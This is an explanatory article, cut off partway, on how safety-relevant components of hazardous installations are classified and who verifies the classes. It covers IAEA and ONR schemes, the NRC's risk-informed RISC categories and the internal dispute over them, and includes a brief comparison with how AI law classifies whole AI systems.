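# Who classifies the safety-relevant components of an AI system, and how a regulator verifies the classification

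## What does it mean to classify a component by its importance to safety?

Safety classification sorts the components of a hazardous installation or product by how much safety depends on each one. A component here is any identifiable part on which safety may depend, such as a pump, a cable, a computer program, a trained AI model, a set of data or a written procedure. Engineers place each component in one of a few classes, and the class determines how strictly people must design, test, buy and maintain it.

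Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear power, where the rules use the term "structures, systems and components". According to *Safety Classification of Structures, Systems and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* (2014), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), designers saw the need to classify equipment in the early days of reactors, and for a long time they worked mostly from experience with particular designs. The IAEA, which publishes safety standards for its member states, issued its first guide in 1979, withdrew it in 2000 because it no longer fitted the agency's own requirements, and published a replacement in 2014. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, observe that nuclear, car and aviation companies all write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated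 use. Writing a safety case includes classifying the system's components by their relevance to safety.

### Safety functions and the parts they depend on

Classification starts with purposes, then moves to equipment. *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025), the guide used by inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a safety function as "a specific purpose that must be accomplished for safety". ONR wants operators to describe that purpose with as little reference as possible to the device that will achieve it. For example, an operator would write "relieve excess pressure" rather than "open the relief valve", because the second already assumes a design choice. If the description names a device, engineers may judge how important the purpose is by the equipment they had in mind for it.

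The IAEA names three basic safety functions that a nuclear power plant must fulfil in every state, including routine operation: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the reactor and the stored fuel, and confining radioactive material. The fuel still needs cooling after the reaction stops because it continues to give off heat.

Each of these is too broad to classify, so engineers break it down until they can see which equipment does what. ONR gives the example of a pond where a plant stores spent fuel. To keep the pond at a safe temperature, the plant has to monitor the temperature and water level, detect leaks, circulate coolant and carry the heat away. Circulating the coolant takes a pump and a motor, and the motor needs electricity, lubrication and a control signal. When an operator classifies a group of equipment like this as a single item, ONR expects the group to include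 everything from the instruments to the power supply.

Some components are vital to safety even though they perform no action. The shell of a reactor's pressure vessel only has to stay intact, but the plant has no separate safety system to deal with its failure. The IAEA therefore lets designers classify the shell directly by what would happen if it broke.

Safety also depends on people and written procedures, and ONR expects operators to classify human actions by a method analogous to the one for equipment. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant through it. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that a light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications,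 and the loss of coolant continued for over two hours. The emergency procedure for a stuck valve also did not state that coolant would keep escaping until somebody closed a second valve, the block valve. Cooling the fuel had therefore come to depend on the light and the procedure as well as the relief valve. *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability*, a later review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), noted that valves of these kinds had stuck open on a number of occasions.

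### What follows from a class

A component's class expresses how sure people need to be that it will do its job. Both ONR and the IAEA recommend three classes, and ONR ties each to a range of reliability. A Class 1 component that works on demand should fail between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 demands. The range is one in 100 to one in 1,000 for Class 2, and one in ten to one in 100 for Class 3. If a component's reliability falls outside the range for its class, ONR expects the operator to justify the difference.

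Nobody can tell by inspecting a valve that its failure rate is one in 100,000, and an operator can hardly run it 100,000 times to find out. A class therefore works mostly through requirements on how people make and look after the component. In Britain, a Class 1 system must, in all but exceptional circumstances, keep working after any single random failure inside it, so designers usually duplicate its parts. They should preferably follow codes written for nuclear use, whereas a general industrial code may be enough for Class 3. The class also governs manufacture, installation, inspection, testing and maintenance for as long as the component is in service.

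American rules have long used a simpler division. A component is "safety-related" if the plant relies on it during and after the accidents that the plant is designed for. Safety-related components receive "special treatment", which the regulator (NRC, 2004) defined as requirements that give more assurance than normal industrial practice that components will perform as designed. The NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *South Texas Project Nuclear Operating Company Requests for Exemption* (2001), a letter from the panel of experts that advises the commission, lists the main requirements as quality assurance, proof that the component withstands earthquakes and harsh surroundings, inspection and testing, and performance monitoring. Classification also affects reporting, because US law attaches the duty to report defects to a legal category of "basic components".

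The quality assurance rules alone contain 18 criteria. The operator of the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, asked to be exempt from 15 of them for components of low importance, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2001). The other three, design control, the handling of faulty parts and corrective action, would still apply to every safety-related component.

The classification also determines how a plant can buy a part. A safety-related part can come from a supplier with a nuclear quality programme. GAIN's *Supplying the Nuclear Industry* explains that the plant or a qualified third party can instead "dedicate" an ordinary commercial part, which means evaluating, testing and inspecting it and documenting that it suits the safety function. A part that is not safety-related needs only standard commercial quality.

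### The equipment list and the people behind it

The classifications go into an equipment list, the controlled record of each component's class. US plants call theirs a Q-list or master equipment list. The IAEA recommends that the record be complete, include the reasons for each classification, and be open to audit by the regulator. It should also be part of the plant's system for controlling design changes, since a modification years later can alter what a component is for.

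The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, for two further reactors planned at the South Texas site, contains a typical list. It is a table with a line for each component and columns for its safety class, location, quality requirements and earthquake category. The logic and control system for the plant's emergency safety equipment is in Safety Class 3 (the numbering is not the British one), with quality assurance requirement B and earthquake category I. The process computer is marked N for non-safety, with quality assurance requirement E and no earthquake category.

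Most people who use a classification list did not help write it. A buyer who orders a spare part, or a planner who schedules a test, looks up the entry and does what it calls for. A wrong entry therefore affects every later task that relies on it, even if no one makes another mistake.

Three parties have a role in classifying components. The operator, the company that runs the installation and holds the licence, proposes the classes in most regimes. The regulator, a public authority, can reject them, though countries differ in how much it decides for itself. ONR, for instance, prescribes no scheme, but its inspectors use an example scheme as a starting point and judge the operator's own arrangements against it. An independent assessor neither runs the installation nor regulates it. In the South Texas case, the NRC's staff hired an outside contractor to review the operator's risk calculations,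 and the NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards then gave its own opinion on the staff's conclusions. EU product law gives a similar role to notified bodies, independent organisations that assess certain products before sale.

### Too low and too high

South Texas is also the best example of misclassification, because the operator found both kinds in one plant. In March 1996 it asked the NRC to approve a quality programme graded by calculated risk. It then sorted every component in 29 safety systems again, by how much the component contributed to the risk of an accident, and compared the results with the existing legal labels.

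| | Significant for risk | Not significant for risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | Label and risk agree: special treatment continues | Class too high for the risk: operator proposes commercial practice |
| **Not safety-related** | Class too low for the risk: 372 components, for upgrading | Label and risk agree: ordinary treatment continues |

The 372 components are the more worrying result because they mattered to the plant's risk, but the rules had not required the operator to treat them as safety-related. The number is small compared with the roughly 44,000 components in the two reactors' safety systems, but one such component may be enough to defeat a safety function. The operator promised to bring them up to safety-related standard as far as possible, and the advisory committee judged that this would make the plant safer.

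Errors in the other direction seem to be far more common. Structural Integrity, an engineering contractor, writes in *Delivering the Nuclear Promise* that plants can move 75 percent of their safety-related components to low significance. The figure may be too high, since the company sells services in this field, but even half that share would mean a great deal of testing and paperwork for parts that hardly affect the risk. Cadwallader (2011), in *Preliminary Cost Information for Nuclear Components*, reported that nuclear-grade steels typically cost up to ten times as much as ordinary industrial ones. Some of that money pays for a better alloy, and some for quality assurance and certificates that trace the metal from the foundry to the finished component.

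The South Texas operator compared failure records and found that components under ordinary commercial treatment failed about as often as those under special treatment. It then recalculated the plant's risk as if the downgraded components would fail ten times as often, and the risk of core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity rose only slightly. The NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the request but pointed out that the failure data came only from normal operation. This is a serious limitation, because much of the special treatment exists so that equipment will work in an earthquake or in the harsh conditions of an accident. The records are decent evidence that special treatment does not make components more reliable in normal operation, but weak evidence about whether it does so in an earthquake or accident.

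Putting everything in the top class would be expensive, and ONR regards it as impracticable for many of the systems that keep a plant running normally, because the control systems are too complex and the pipework too extensive to build to that standard. The IAEA also warns against "over-categorization". If an engineer assumes, for every minor upset, that all the other protections have failed as well, almost every function will look vital. The agency therefore tells designers to assume that the other independent functions work during such events. Inspectors and maintenance crews also have limited time, and if everything is classed as critical, they can't use the classification to decide how to spend it.

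The two errors also affect different people. When a component's class is too high, the operator pays a measurable amount for it every year. When the class is too low, the operator pays nothing extra until something fails, and then the public may bear much of the harm. That is a reason for someone other than the operator to review the list, even if the operator is honest.

US rules now account for both mismatches. The eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, the current text of the regulation, has one category for safety-related components with functions of low significance and another for components that lack the label but perform significant functions. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would go further by adding an optional set of quality assurance criteria, which applicants would grade by each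 component's contribution to safety and risk. Power Magazine reported that the agency bundled this and 16 other measures into a single proposal on July 1, 2026. In some cases the NRC would also stop overseeing suppliers. Misclassifying a component would do more damage under such a rule, because more would depend on its class.

### Hazard, importance and performance

Discussions of safety classification often treat three separate questions as one: whether a whole installation or product is hazardous, which of its parts matter to safety, and whether those parts work.

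The US Department of Energy classifies entire nuclear facilities by overall hazard, as Hazard Category 1, 2 or 3. *DOE Safety Classification and the Resultant NQA-1 Acceptance Requirements*, by EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, compares the quality rules for facilities in those categories with the commercial industry's practice of classifying individual components. A facility's category does not show which of its components matter to safety. Even the most hazardous plant contains thousands of components that could fail without consequence, and the safety of a much less hazardous one may depend on a single ventilation fan.

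A high safety class is not evidence that a component works. The class sets the requirements, and only design reviews, tests and operating records can show that the component meets them. ONR cautions its inspectors that using a classification scheme correctly does not by itself make the safety measures suitable or sufficient. Even a flawless test programme can miss a vital component if nobody has listed it as important to safety.

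Safety classification, strictly speaking, identifies which parts of a system matter to safety. AI law mostly deals with the hazard posed by the system as a whole. The EU's AI Act, for example, sorts AI systems largely by their intended use. A regulator can therefore rank a system as high-risk even though nobody has recorded whether preventing harm depends on the trained model, the filter that screens its outputs, or the procedure staff would use to switch it off.

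## How is a component's safety class worked out?

To classify a component, engineers ask what it is for and how bad the consequences would be if it failed when the plant needed it. Schemes differ mainly in how much they rely on calculated probabilities. A deterministic classification follows fixed rules about what a component does in a defined set of accidents. A risk-informed classification also calculates how much the component's failure would raise the probability of an accident. The IAEA recommends starting from fixed rules and adding the calculation where it helps, and ONR reports that the association of western European nuclear regulators takes the same position.

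### From accidents to components

The IAEA's method begins with a list of postulated initiating events, which are failures or hazards that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe. Designers estimate how often each would occur. An "anticipated operational occurrence" is a disturbance the plant will probably experience during its life. A "design basis accident" is rarer, but designers must show that the plant's safety systems can deal with it. "Design extension conditions" are even more severe, and some involve a melted core. Since nobody can analyse every variant, designers group similar events and study the most demanding case in each group.

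For each of these situations, the designers then list the specific functions that the three basic safety functions depend on. They treat each plant state separately because a reactor at full power and one open for refuelling need different actions to fulfil the same three basic functions. The list covers prevention, detection and accident response, along with supporting functions and the monitoring that staff and outside emergency services would rely on. Under this method, the instruments that show whether a relief valve has closed, which misled the operators at Three Mile Island, would probably belong to at least the lowest safety category.

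Designers next put each function in a category. They assume that the function fails when it is needed, and rate the severity of the worst result. Severity is high if the release of radioactive material could exceed the regulator's limits for design basis accidents, or if a key physical quantity, such as temperature or pressure, could exceed the limits set for those accidents. It is medium if either could exceed the stricter limits for anticipated occurrences, and low if workers could receive more than their authorised dose.

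A function's rank also depends on how urgently it is needed. After an accident, the plant first has to reach a "controlled state", in which the main safety functions are working and can continue long enough for staff to bring the plant to a "safe state". It can maintain the safe state for a long time. The IAEA ranks functions that achieve the controlled state higher than those that achieve the safe state, because they usually have to start automatically or within a short time.

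| What the function does | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a controlled state after an anticipated occurrence or design basis accident | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
| Reaches and maintains a safe state | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 3 |
| Limits the consequences of design extension conditions | Category 2 or 3 | None | None |

Suppose a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. Emergency systems inject water to bring the plant to a controlled state. Without this injection, the fuel could overheat and release radioactive material, so the function belongs in Category 1. Hours later, staff lower the pressure and connect a separate system that removes the remaining heat over the following weeks. The consequences of failure may be just as severe, but there is more time to respond, so this function belongs in Category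 2.

The bottom row of the table can put equipment for the worst accidents in a lower category than equipment for lesser ones. The IAEA's reason is that core melt is much less likely than a design basis accident, so the plant will need that equipment less often. A function goes in Category 2 if it backs up a Category 1 function and the plant needs it to control a design extension condition without core melt.

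After categorizing the functions, the designers give each component a starting class with the same number as the category of its function. A component with several functions takes the highest class. Designers can then adjust the result. For example, if the plant would not need a certain pump until two days after the accident, there may be time to repair it or bring in another, so they may lower its class if they can demonstrate that it will be reliable enough. These steps don't depend on how a component works inside, so they apply to computer programs as well as pumps.

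Like the pressure vessel's shell, some other components get their class directly from the damage their failure would do. They include radiation shielding, high-quality piping and the concrete walls that protect one piece of equipment from another. A fire or flood barrier must be at least Class 3 if the plant's hazard analysis assumes it will hold.

If an unclassified display shares a cable with a Class 1 protection system, a fault in the display might disable the protection. The IAEA therefore calls for a device, such as an optical isolator or an automatic valve, between connected components of different classes, and puts that device in the higher class. Designers must also classify any component that serves no safety function but could impair one by failing.

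In the last step, designers confirm the classes against the accident analysis, then compare them with a calculation of how much each component reduces the plant's overall risk. The IAEA expects the classes and the calculation to agree in general. If they do not, the designers have to find out why and justify the class they choose. They repeat the whole process as the design develops.

### American and British classes

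American law uses a simpler test. Under the definitions in the NRC's reactor licensing rules, a component is safety-related if the plant relies on it, during and after a design basis event, for any one of three things:

- the integrity of the reactor coolant pressure boundary, meaning the vessel, pipes and valves that hold the pressurised cooling water;
- the ability to shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down;
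- the ability to prevent or limit accidents that could give people outside the site a radiation dose comparable to the limits in the NRC's siting rules.

A component that meets any of these criteria is safety-related. The definition has no grades, so the emergency injection pump gets the same label as a small valve that matters in only one of the listed accidents.

The label therefore depends heavily on which accidents are on the list. The NRC pointed out in its 2004 notice on risk-informed classification that even the deterministic approach contains unstated judgements about probability. For example, designers do not analyse rupture of the reactor vessel, because the regulator considers it too improbable. In 2026 the NRC proposed to define "design basis event" in its rules and to publish data-based numerical thresholds for sorting events into groups. This could change which components count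 as safety-related even if the plants stayed the same.

Britain grades both functions and components. In ONR's example scheme, a Category A function plays a principal role in nuclear safety, a Category B function makes a significant contribution, and Category C covers the rest. To find the category, the operator estimates the radiation dose a person would receive if nothing performed the function, and how often the plant would need it. ONR provides two charts of dose against frequency, one for people on the site and one for people outside it. The operator gives the function the higher of the two resulting categories. If the function lies near a boundary and the figures are uncertain, the operator chooses the more demanding category.

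The class of a component then depends on the category of its function and on how prominent the component is in delivering it.

| | Principal means | Significant means | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Category A function** | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| **Category B function** | Class 2 | Class 3 | |
| **Category C function** | Class 3 | | |

ONR expects a civil reactor to have at least two shutdown systems that work in different ways. If the operator treats shutdown as a single Category A function, the main system would be Class 1 and the other would normally be Class 2.

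ONR has ruled out some of the obvious ways an operator could argue for a lower class in this table to get cheaper equipment. The operator cannot normally avoid having a Class 1 system by describing both shutdown systems as merely "significant". Nor can it usually replace one Class 1 system with two Class 2 systems. The category of a function also stays the same however many systems deliver it, so a designer cannot argue that removing heat is less important because the plant has four ways of doing it.

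ONR allows adjustments for reasons the charts leave out. An operator might raise a category because an accident would leave a long and dangerous clean-up, or lower the category of a preventive function if it raises that of the matching protective function. ONR is wary of any fixed time after which components automatically drop a class. It wants case-by-case evidence that staff could restore the function before the consequences grew worse.

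### Adding calculated risk

After Three Mile Island, the main investigations recommended that the NRC make wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. Such an assessment models a plant by combining the frequency of each initiating event with the probability that the equipment and people meant to respond will fail. One of its main results is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that would seriously damage the fuel. Engineers can change one component in the model and see how much the core damage frequency changes.

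The South Texas operator used such a model for its reclassification in the 1990s. At first the NRC relaxed only the quality assurance rules for components of low significance. This saved the operator less than it had hoped, because replacement parts still had to meet separate rules on earthquakes, harsh environments and pressure equipment. That experience was a principal reason the NRC adopted a general rule in 2004, section 50.69 of its regulations, which operators can choose to follow.

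The rule keeps the safety-related label and adds a second criterion, whether the component performs a "safety significant" function. The eCFR defines this as a function whose loss or degradation could have a significant adverse effect on risk, safety margins or defence in depth (the use of several independent layers of protection). Together, the two criteria produce four "risk-informed safety classes", or RISC.

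| Class | Safety-related? | Safety significant? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RISC-1** | Yes | Yes | All special treatment stays, and the operator checks that it also supports the performance assumed in the risk model |
| **RISC-2** | No | Yes | Existing requirements stay, and the operator makes the same check |
| **RISC-3** | Yes | No | Most special treatment ends, but the operator must have "reasonable confidence" that the component will work in a design basis accident |
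| **RISC-4** | No | No | The listed special requirements end and nothing replaces them |

The operator must have a risk model, reviewed by outside experts, that covers at least accidents that begin inside the plant while it runs at full power. Many plants have no equally detailed model for earthquakes, fires or periods of shutdown, and the rule requires the operator to consider those by other means. According to the NRC's notice, the guidance makes these other methods deliberately cautious, so they tend to keep components in the significant classes.

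Operators also have to classify whole systems, so they can't move only the expensive valves in a system to a lower class and ignore the rest. They must review the results at least once every two refuelling outages and report to the NRC any event that would have stopped a RISC-1 or RISC-2 component from performing its significant function.

A panel at the plant makes the final decision, and it must include experts in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. NRC staff watched panels try out draft guidance in pilot exercises led by the Wolf Creek, Surry, Quad Cities and Palo Verde plants. At every pilot, they noted that the panel needed to consider how the plant would remove heat from the containment building over the long term. The panels also had difficulty relating functions, which determine significance, to components, which the risk model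 measures and staff maintain. Pipes needed a separate method, because a burst pipe can flood or damage equipment unrelated to the pipe's own function.

### Two measures of importance

Two numbers from the risk model do most of the initial sorting. The first, risk achievement worth, measures how much worse the plant would be without the component:

*Risk achievement worth = core damage frequency if the component has failed ÷ normal core damage frequency*

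Fussell-Vesely importance, named after two reliability engineers, measures how much of the present risk involves the component's failure:

*Fussell-Vesely importance = (normal core damage frequency − core damage frequency if the component never fails) ÷ normal core damage frequency*

The usual thresholds come from NEI 00-04, a guideline written for the rule by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. A component counts as significant if its risk achievement worth is above 2 or its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005. The threshold is 20 for the risk achievement worth of a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several similar components at once. Engineers repeat the calculations for the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity.

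For example, a plant might have a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. When the engineers assume that a certain valve has failed, the frequency triples to 3 in 100,000, so the valve's risk achievement worth is 3, which is above the threshold. When they assume instead that the valve never fails, the frequency falls by 0.3 percent, so the valve's Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.003, which is below the threshold of 0.005. The valve is significant because exceeding one of the two thresholds is enough. It goes in RISC-1 if it is safety-related and in RISC-2 if it is not.

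The two results are compatible, and together they show how reliable the valve is. In a simple model, dividing the Fussell-Vesely value by one less than the risk achievement worth gives the odds that the component will fail. For this valve, that is 0.003 divided by 2, or about one failure in 670 demands. The valve contributes little to today's risk because it seldom fails, but if it did fail, the plant would have little backup.

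A good reason to use both measures is that a low Fussell-Vesely value may partly result from careful maintenance that the component would lose in a lower class. If the valve in the example failed five times as often, its Fussell-Vesely importance would rise to about 0.015, three times the threshold, although the core damage frequency would increase by only 1.2 percent.

Both measures are ratios, so a component that adds the same risk at two plants can be above the threshold at one and below it at the other. Suppose that failure of the same valve also adds 2 in 100,000 a year at an older plant, where the normal core damage frequency is 4 in 100,000. The total rises to 6 in 100,000, which gives a risk achievement worth of 1.5, below the threshold. A threshold based on a ratio is therefore useful for deciding which components deserve attention within one plant, but a poor way to compare components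 between plants.

The thresholds are also only in the guidance. *Final Rulemaking to Add New Section 10 CFR 50.69* (Reyes, 2004), which sent the rule to the commissioners for approval, acknowledged that the rule has no criteria for deciding when a function is "significant" or a component's significance is "low". The NRC's staff expected most operators to follow the guidance and planned to make this a condition of their licences. But they warned that plants might use different working definitions, and that the agency might find it harder to defend a classification against a legal challenge. Adding criteria to the rule would have meant resolving significant technical issues first, and the staff did not recommend waiting.

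### The dispute over RISC-3

The most serious objections came from inside the NRC and concerned RISC-3, the safety-related components that would lose most of their special treatment. In *Differing Professional View*, Fischer (2002) argued that the proposed rule would not adequately protect the public. He was an NRC engineer who had worked on risk-informed regulation since the mid-1980s, strongly supported it, and had helped to review the South Texas exemption.

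He argued partly that RISC-3 included more than the unimportant vents and drains that supporters of the rule often described. At South Texas, about 75 percent of the safety-related pumps and valves were rated low in significance. They included the main steam isolation valves, the pumps that spray water into the containment building after an accident, and most of the valves that seal that building.

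Fischer's main argument concerned changes to many components at once. An importance measure is calculated for one component, or one modelled group, at a time, on the assumption that everything else stays as reliable as before, but the rule would let an operator reduce testing and maintenance on thousands of components together. To allow for this, the draft guidance suggested multiplying the failure probabilities of all RISC-3 components by a factor of 2 to 5 and checking that the plant's total risk rose only slightly. Fischer wrote that there was no technical basis for assuming that the real change would stay within that factor. The range came from the statistical spread in the reliability of typical equipment, and nobody had data on the effect of reducing testing and maintenance.

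The factor may be too small because components can fail from a shared cause. If either of two valves can do a job, and each fails once in 1,000 demands, both will fail together once in a million demands, provided their failures are independent. If each becomes five times less reliable, that rises to once in 40,000, which may still be tolerable. But if the plant stops replacing a seal that hardens with age, both valves may stick at the same time, so the second would give no protection. Risk models include common-cause failures within a system, but Fischer noted that they typically omit those that cross between systems, although a change in maintenance policy can easily affect several systems. He suggested a harsher test, in which engineers assume that selected groups of RISC-3 components do not work and examine the result.

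He also doubted that ordinary commercial practice would reveal such problems in time. A study for the NRC by a national laboratory in Idaho had found that commercial practice varied widely, and that commercial standards alone did not give reasonable confidence that a component would work. The South Texas operator had initially said that briefly starting a pump, or opening and closing a valve, would be a sufficient test. NRC staff disagreed, because a valve that moves freely in such a test may not close against the flow from a broken pipe. Fischer also criticised the operator's finding that commercial-grade components failed about as often as safety-related ones. Plants reported commercial-grade failures voluntarily, so the database probably missed some.

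Two colleagues raised similar concerns, according to Nuclear Monitor (2004), a publication of anti-nuclear campaigners. One of them, Fair (2002), wrote in *Differing Professional View Concerning the Proposed 10 CFR 50.69 Rulemaking* that the treatment requirements for RISC-3 were insufficient.

The agency accepted some of this. In the draft Reyes sent to the commissioners in June 2004, the staff had added a requirement that the treatment of RISC-3 components be consistent with the assumptions used to classify them. To address common-cause failures, operators would also have to find the cause of any significant problem and prevent it from happening again. According to the explanatory text, merely exercising a pump or valve was not enough. Nuclear Monitor reported that the three engineers eventually agreed with this draft.

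A majority of the commissioners then approved the rule with a new, shorter passage on RISC-3, according to the transcript of the October 7 vote, the NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2004). The new passage kept the requirements on consistency and on finding causes. The staff's draft had also required operators to document how they treat these components, but the adopted passage does not mention documentation. Reed (2005), in a presentation by the NRC's project manager for the rule, described the change as a move to a more performance-based approach, in which the regulator specifies the result and the operator chooses the method. The engineers objected again in a later memo, which Nuclear Monitor quotes from a trade newsletter, writing that the final rule raised more safety concerns than the version published for comment in 2003.

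In its published reply, the Commission said that RISC-3 components have low significance individually, that the classification process is robust, and that operators must monitor performance and adjust. It saw no need to approve treatment programmes in advance, although it planned sample inspections. Its view of the evidence about commercial parts was closer to Fischer's than to the industry's, and it said that a single study it had not reviewed could not support broad conclusions.

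That reply only partly answers the objection. The same notice acknowledges that some components in the low group can collectively have a significant effect on safety, and Fischer's objection was never about their individual significance. The duty to investigate causes is a real safeguard, but it takes effect only after someone notices a failure. For equipment that stands idle until an accident, noticing a failure in time depends heavily on how realistic the periodic tests are.

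### Part 53 and Finnish practice

The NRC has since written a second set of rules for new reactors, known as Part 53. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* reports that the commissioners approved it on March 26, 2026. The official text, eCFR's *Safety categorization and special treatments*, requires at least three classes: "safety-related", "non-safety-related but safety-significant" and "non-safety-significant".

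The middle class closely resembles RISC-2, but an applicant under Part 53 uses risk analysis from the beginning, whereas a plant uses Section 50.69 to correct a classification it already has. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the applicant must carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination of the two. The older rules relied on worst-case analyses and standard assumptions, such as the failure of any single component.

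Part 53 does not require a counterpart to RISC-3. A designer who starts with a risk analysis has less reason to create a group of components that the law treats as vital but that matter little in practice, so much of the argument of 2002 to 2004 may not arise for these reactors. But the quality of the risk analysis matters more, and a new design has little operating history to base it on.

The class affects when building work can start. Under the eCFR definitions, installing a safety-related component counts as construction, and so does installing a safety-significant one if its special treatment includes requirements on design or installation. The NRC's 2026 proposal would narrow the definition of construction to components whose safety-significant performance could depend on how they are built.

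Finland has stayed closer to the IAEA's approach. The classification guide from its regulator, STUK, is YVL B.2, which has Safety Classes 1, 2 and 3 and a class called EYT for everything without a nuclear safety classification. Class 1 is mainly for the fuel and for structures whose failure could itself cause a serious accident, such as the reactor vessel. Class 2 includes the systems that bring the plant to a controlled state after a postulated accident. Class 3 includes systems that then bring the plant to a safe state, as well as equipment for managing severe accidents.

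The same number can therefore mean different things in different countries. An emergency injection system would typically be Class 1 in Britain and Class 2 in Finland, while in the United States it would be safety-related and probably RISC-1. Finland and the United States also use risk assessment differently. Finnish operators assign classes mainly by deterministic rules and check the result with the plant's risk model, so each component has one class that reflects both. American operators using section 50.69 keep the deterministic label and add a risk-informed class beside it. Components on which the two methods disagree are easy to find in the American system because they are in RISC-2 and RISC-3, but in the Finnish system a reader would have to look for disagreements in the reasons behind each class.

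### Aircraft, cars and factories

Aircraft makers classify failures before they classify equipment. For each aircraft function, they ask what would happen if it were lost or worked wrongly, and rate the effect as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or of no safety effect. A catastrophic failure would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of those on board, and must be "extremely improbable", which for large aircraft means about once in a billion flight hours. The figures are about once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure and once in 100,000 for a major one. Engineers have no accepted way to show that software meets such numbers, so the rating determines how rigorously they must develop it. The software standard DO-178C has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure down to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives,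 Level D has 26 and Level E has none. Rating a failure too low therefore reduces the scrutiny of all the work that depends on the rating, as happened with a new flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX.

Carmakers use a scale that also takes account of the driver. Under the standard ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for the severity of the injuries (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the event would be dangerous (E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm (C1 to C3). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. Adding up the digits gives the same result: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Sudden loss of all braking on a motorway might score S3, E4 and C3, which is ASIL D, while the same failure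 in a rarer driving situation would score lower. The scale is derived from the safety integrity levels of the industrial standard IEC 61508, which run from SIL 1 to SIL 4 and, for equipment that works on demand, correspond to ranges of failure probability. SIL 3 and SIL 4 together cover the same range as ONR's Class 1, from one failure in 1,000 demands to one in 100,000. ISO 26262 is more permissive than ONR about combining weaker parts. Engineers can meet an ASIL D requirement with two elements developed to ASIL B if they can show that the two are sufficiently independent.

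## Does the operator or the regulator decide?

Competent engineers can apply the same method to the same component and assign it different classes. In the British scheme, for example, they might disagree about whether a pump is the principal means of cooling the fuel or only a significant one, which could determine whether it is Class 1 or Class 2. It therefore matters who applies the method and who can overrule them. High-hazard industries assign these roles in at least five ways.

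| Regime | Who assigns the class | Who checks it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **British nuclear plants** | Operator or designer | ONR, which reviews the method and samples the results | ONR, by withholding its permission |
| **Slovenian nuclear plants** | Operator | An approved expert, then the regulator | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| **US medical devices** | The regulator, for each type of device | Expert panels and public comment | The regulator, by reclassifying the type |
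| **EU medical devices** | Manufacturer, under rules in the law | A notified body, for devices above the lowest class | A national authority or the European Commission |
| **British offshore installations** | Operator | An independent verifier | The regulator, by refusing to accept the safety case |

### The operator classifies and the regulator reviews

In nuclear power, the company applying to build or run a plant normally proposes the classes. Nine national regulators described their practice for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Report on the Survey of the Design Review of New Reactor Applications* (2018). Most replied that the applicant explains its approach to classification, and applicants commonly also supply the list of classified components.

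Britain relies on the conditions in the operator's site licence. Condition 14 requires adequate arrangements for producing safety cases, and ONR expects these to set out the classification method. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case, in which the operator should identify the safety functions and the components that deliver them. Condition 28 requires regular inspection, maintenance and testing of anything that may affect safety. An operator that classifies components poorly can therefore breach its licence, even though no law specifies which components belong in Class 1. In 2025 ONR removed prescriptive language from its guidance.

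For a new type of reactor, ONR starts its review before any operator has a licence. EDF and AREVA, the French companies behind the UK EPR reactor, classified its components and gave ONR a probabilistic risk assessment, but did not explain how the assessment had informed the classification. ONR raised a formal issue about the method and, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, expected the companies to submit a methodology with worked examples. ONR withheld its final acceptance of the design until the companies had resolved this and the other outstanding issues, and granted it in December 2012.

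France works in a similar way. The applicant describes its classification approach and provides the list, and the safety authority reviews both with help from a technical institute (the two merged in 2025). For the Flamanville 3 reactor, the authority also submitted the approach to its advisory committee.

In the United States, the NRC does its most extensive review when a vendor asks it to certify a standard design. A company that later wants to build the design adopts most of the certified information, and NRC staff concentrate on the site and any departures from the design. This avoids repeating the review, but a mistake in the certified classification could reach every plant built to that design. Under section 50.69, the optional rule on risk-informed classes, the NRC approves an operator's classification process through a licence amendment. The operator can then classify its systems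 without asking the NRC to approve each component's class.

### The classification itself needs approval

Slovenia's *Rules on Radiation and Nuclear Safety Factors (JV5)* (Official Gazette of the Republic of Slovenia, 2016) make safety classification part of a nuclear plant's design bases, the conditions and assumptions that the design must satisfy. A company that wants to build a plant submits a safety analysis report with an opinion from an approved nuclear safety expert. The Slovenian Nuclear Safety Administration must approve the report as part of its decision. The company needs another opinion and another approval for trial operation, and again for the operating licence.

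The Slovenian authority told the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that this is a process for approving the classification and that the expert's independent evaluation is obligatory. The authority handles changes at an operating plant the same way, but less intensively. Rules on authorised experts published on gov.si require each expert organisation to maintain a quality management system and have a responsible manager with expertise in nuclear and radiation safety.

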